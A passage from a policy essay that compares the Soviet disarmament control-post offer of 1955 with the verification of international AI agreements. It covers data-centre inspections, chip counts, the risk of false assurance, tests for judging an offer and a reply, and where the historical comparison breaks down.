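The opposing argument is that governments would relax too soon. The IAEA once concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. It now considers a much broader range of information about each country. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden data centre, and inspectors visit a declared site and find everything in order. A minister might well feel reassured, but the chance is still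 20 per cent, because the inspectors would have found the same whether or not a secret site existed.

Officials could learn more by counting chips at the factory. If the count had a 70 per cent chance of exposing a diversion of chips, a clean result should lower their estimate from 20 to 7 per cent. Whether partial monitoring gives false assurance therefore depends on what is monitored and how officials interpret the results. Visits to declared sites give false assurance if officials treat them as evidence about undeclared ones, while factory counts provide some evidence about both.

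The more serious danger may be that a modest system delays a stronger one. Governments that had set up the modest system could present it as enough, and companies that disliked stronger rules could cite it as a reason not to adopt them. The posts in the Soviet proposal could have stayed at the same railways for ten years and still been useful for detecting army movements, but an AI agreement with a fixed limit might lose most of its value in two or three years. A partial offer is safer to accept if it expires on a set date or if the parties have to review the limit every six months.

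Verification also carries risks unrelated to cheating. Baker and colleagues warn that it could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. In its brief on AI verification, which CADE summarises in *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board likewise looks for methods that do not undermine confidentiality.

### Tests for an offer and a reply

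The events of 1955 suggest some questions to ask about an offer of this kind:

- Does it name the places? Moscow left the objects of control undefined in May 1955. A serious AI offer would list data centres by address and power supply, and say how large a new one has to be before it joins the list.
- Could the monitors detect the violation that matters? Chip counts can expose a build-up, but not a developer who skips a safety test.
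- How easily could the host go round them? The Korean teams sat at ports that little traffic used. A chip count that left out one packaging plant would have the same defect.
- Can monitors report without the host's permission or a joint vote? For instruments, this means that both sides receive the readings at the same moment.
- What does the offer cost before anyone accepts it? Publishing a complete list of large data centres would cost something at once, since outsiders could compare it with satellite pictures.
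- Are the attached conditions ones that the other side could accept? If Beijing demanded an end to all American chip controls in return for a few inspections, that clause could do the work of the Soviet demand on foreign bases. An American demand to enter Chinese military computing centres first could do the same.

The government that receives the offer needs some tests for itself:

- Has it decided whether it wants an agreement? Washington had not, and spent the rest of 1955 finding out.
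- Does it ask about the missing details within weeks? For AI, these would include the number of sites and the choice of inspectors.
- Has it said what answer would satisfy it? The British never told Moscow this in 1955.
- Does it propose a trial that a sincere rival could accept? One data centre in each country, with sealed power meters and short-notice visits for six months, would be a reasonable start. A demand for access to every site would repeat the mistake of pairing the posts with flights over the whole Soviet Union.
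- If it withdraws its own earlier proposals, does it explain which ones and why? The American reservation of September 1955 covered every earlier position at once.

### Where the comparison with 1955 fails

The Soviet government owned the railways and ports that it offered to open, but most of the leading American AI systems and the data centres that run them belong to private companies. Washington would probably need a new law to let foreign officials in, and the companies would object that competitors might learn their secrets. But companies can make offers before their governments do, as OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer show, although neither company can commit a rival in another country.

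A second difference is that AI chips have many civilian uses. An observer who saw two hundred tanks at a junction knew they belonged to an army. The same chips can screen for cancer and later plan a cyberattack, and the power meter readings would look much the same. Limits on AI therefore have to deal with how people use the equipment much more than limits on armies did, and use is harder to observe from a fixed place.

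Copying makes a breach harder to reverse for AI than for troops. A government that found ten hidden divisions could insist that they disband, but once someone has copied a model's weights, inspectors can never be sure they have found every copy.

AI also changes faster than negotiators usually work. The Subcommittee needed about a year to settle the numbers for armies, and divisions changed little between 1955 and 1956. If negotiators took as long to agree on an AI training limit, then by the day they signed, the hidden site in the example above would need only a third as much time to break the limit as when they started.

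Two differences from 1955 make AI easier to monitor. First, satellites now give each side a fair picture of the other's largest data centres without any agreement, whereas in 1955 the West could see very little of the Soviet interior. Second, so few companies can produce advanced AI chips that inspectors at a small number of plants could observe nearly all new supply. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect that production to spread in the next few years. No offer of control posts in 1955 could have covered anything comparable, because many countries can train soldiers or mine uranium, and neither armies nor bomb material came from a few factories in third countries.
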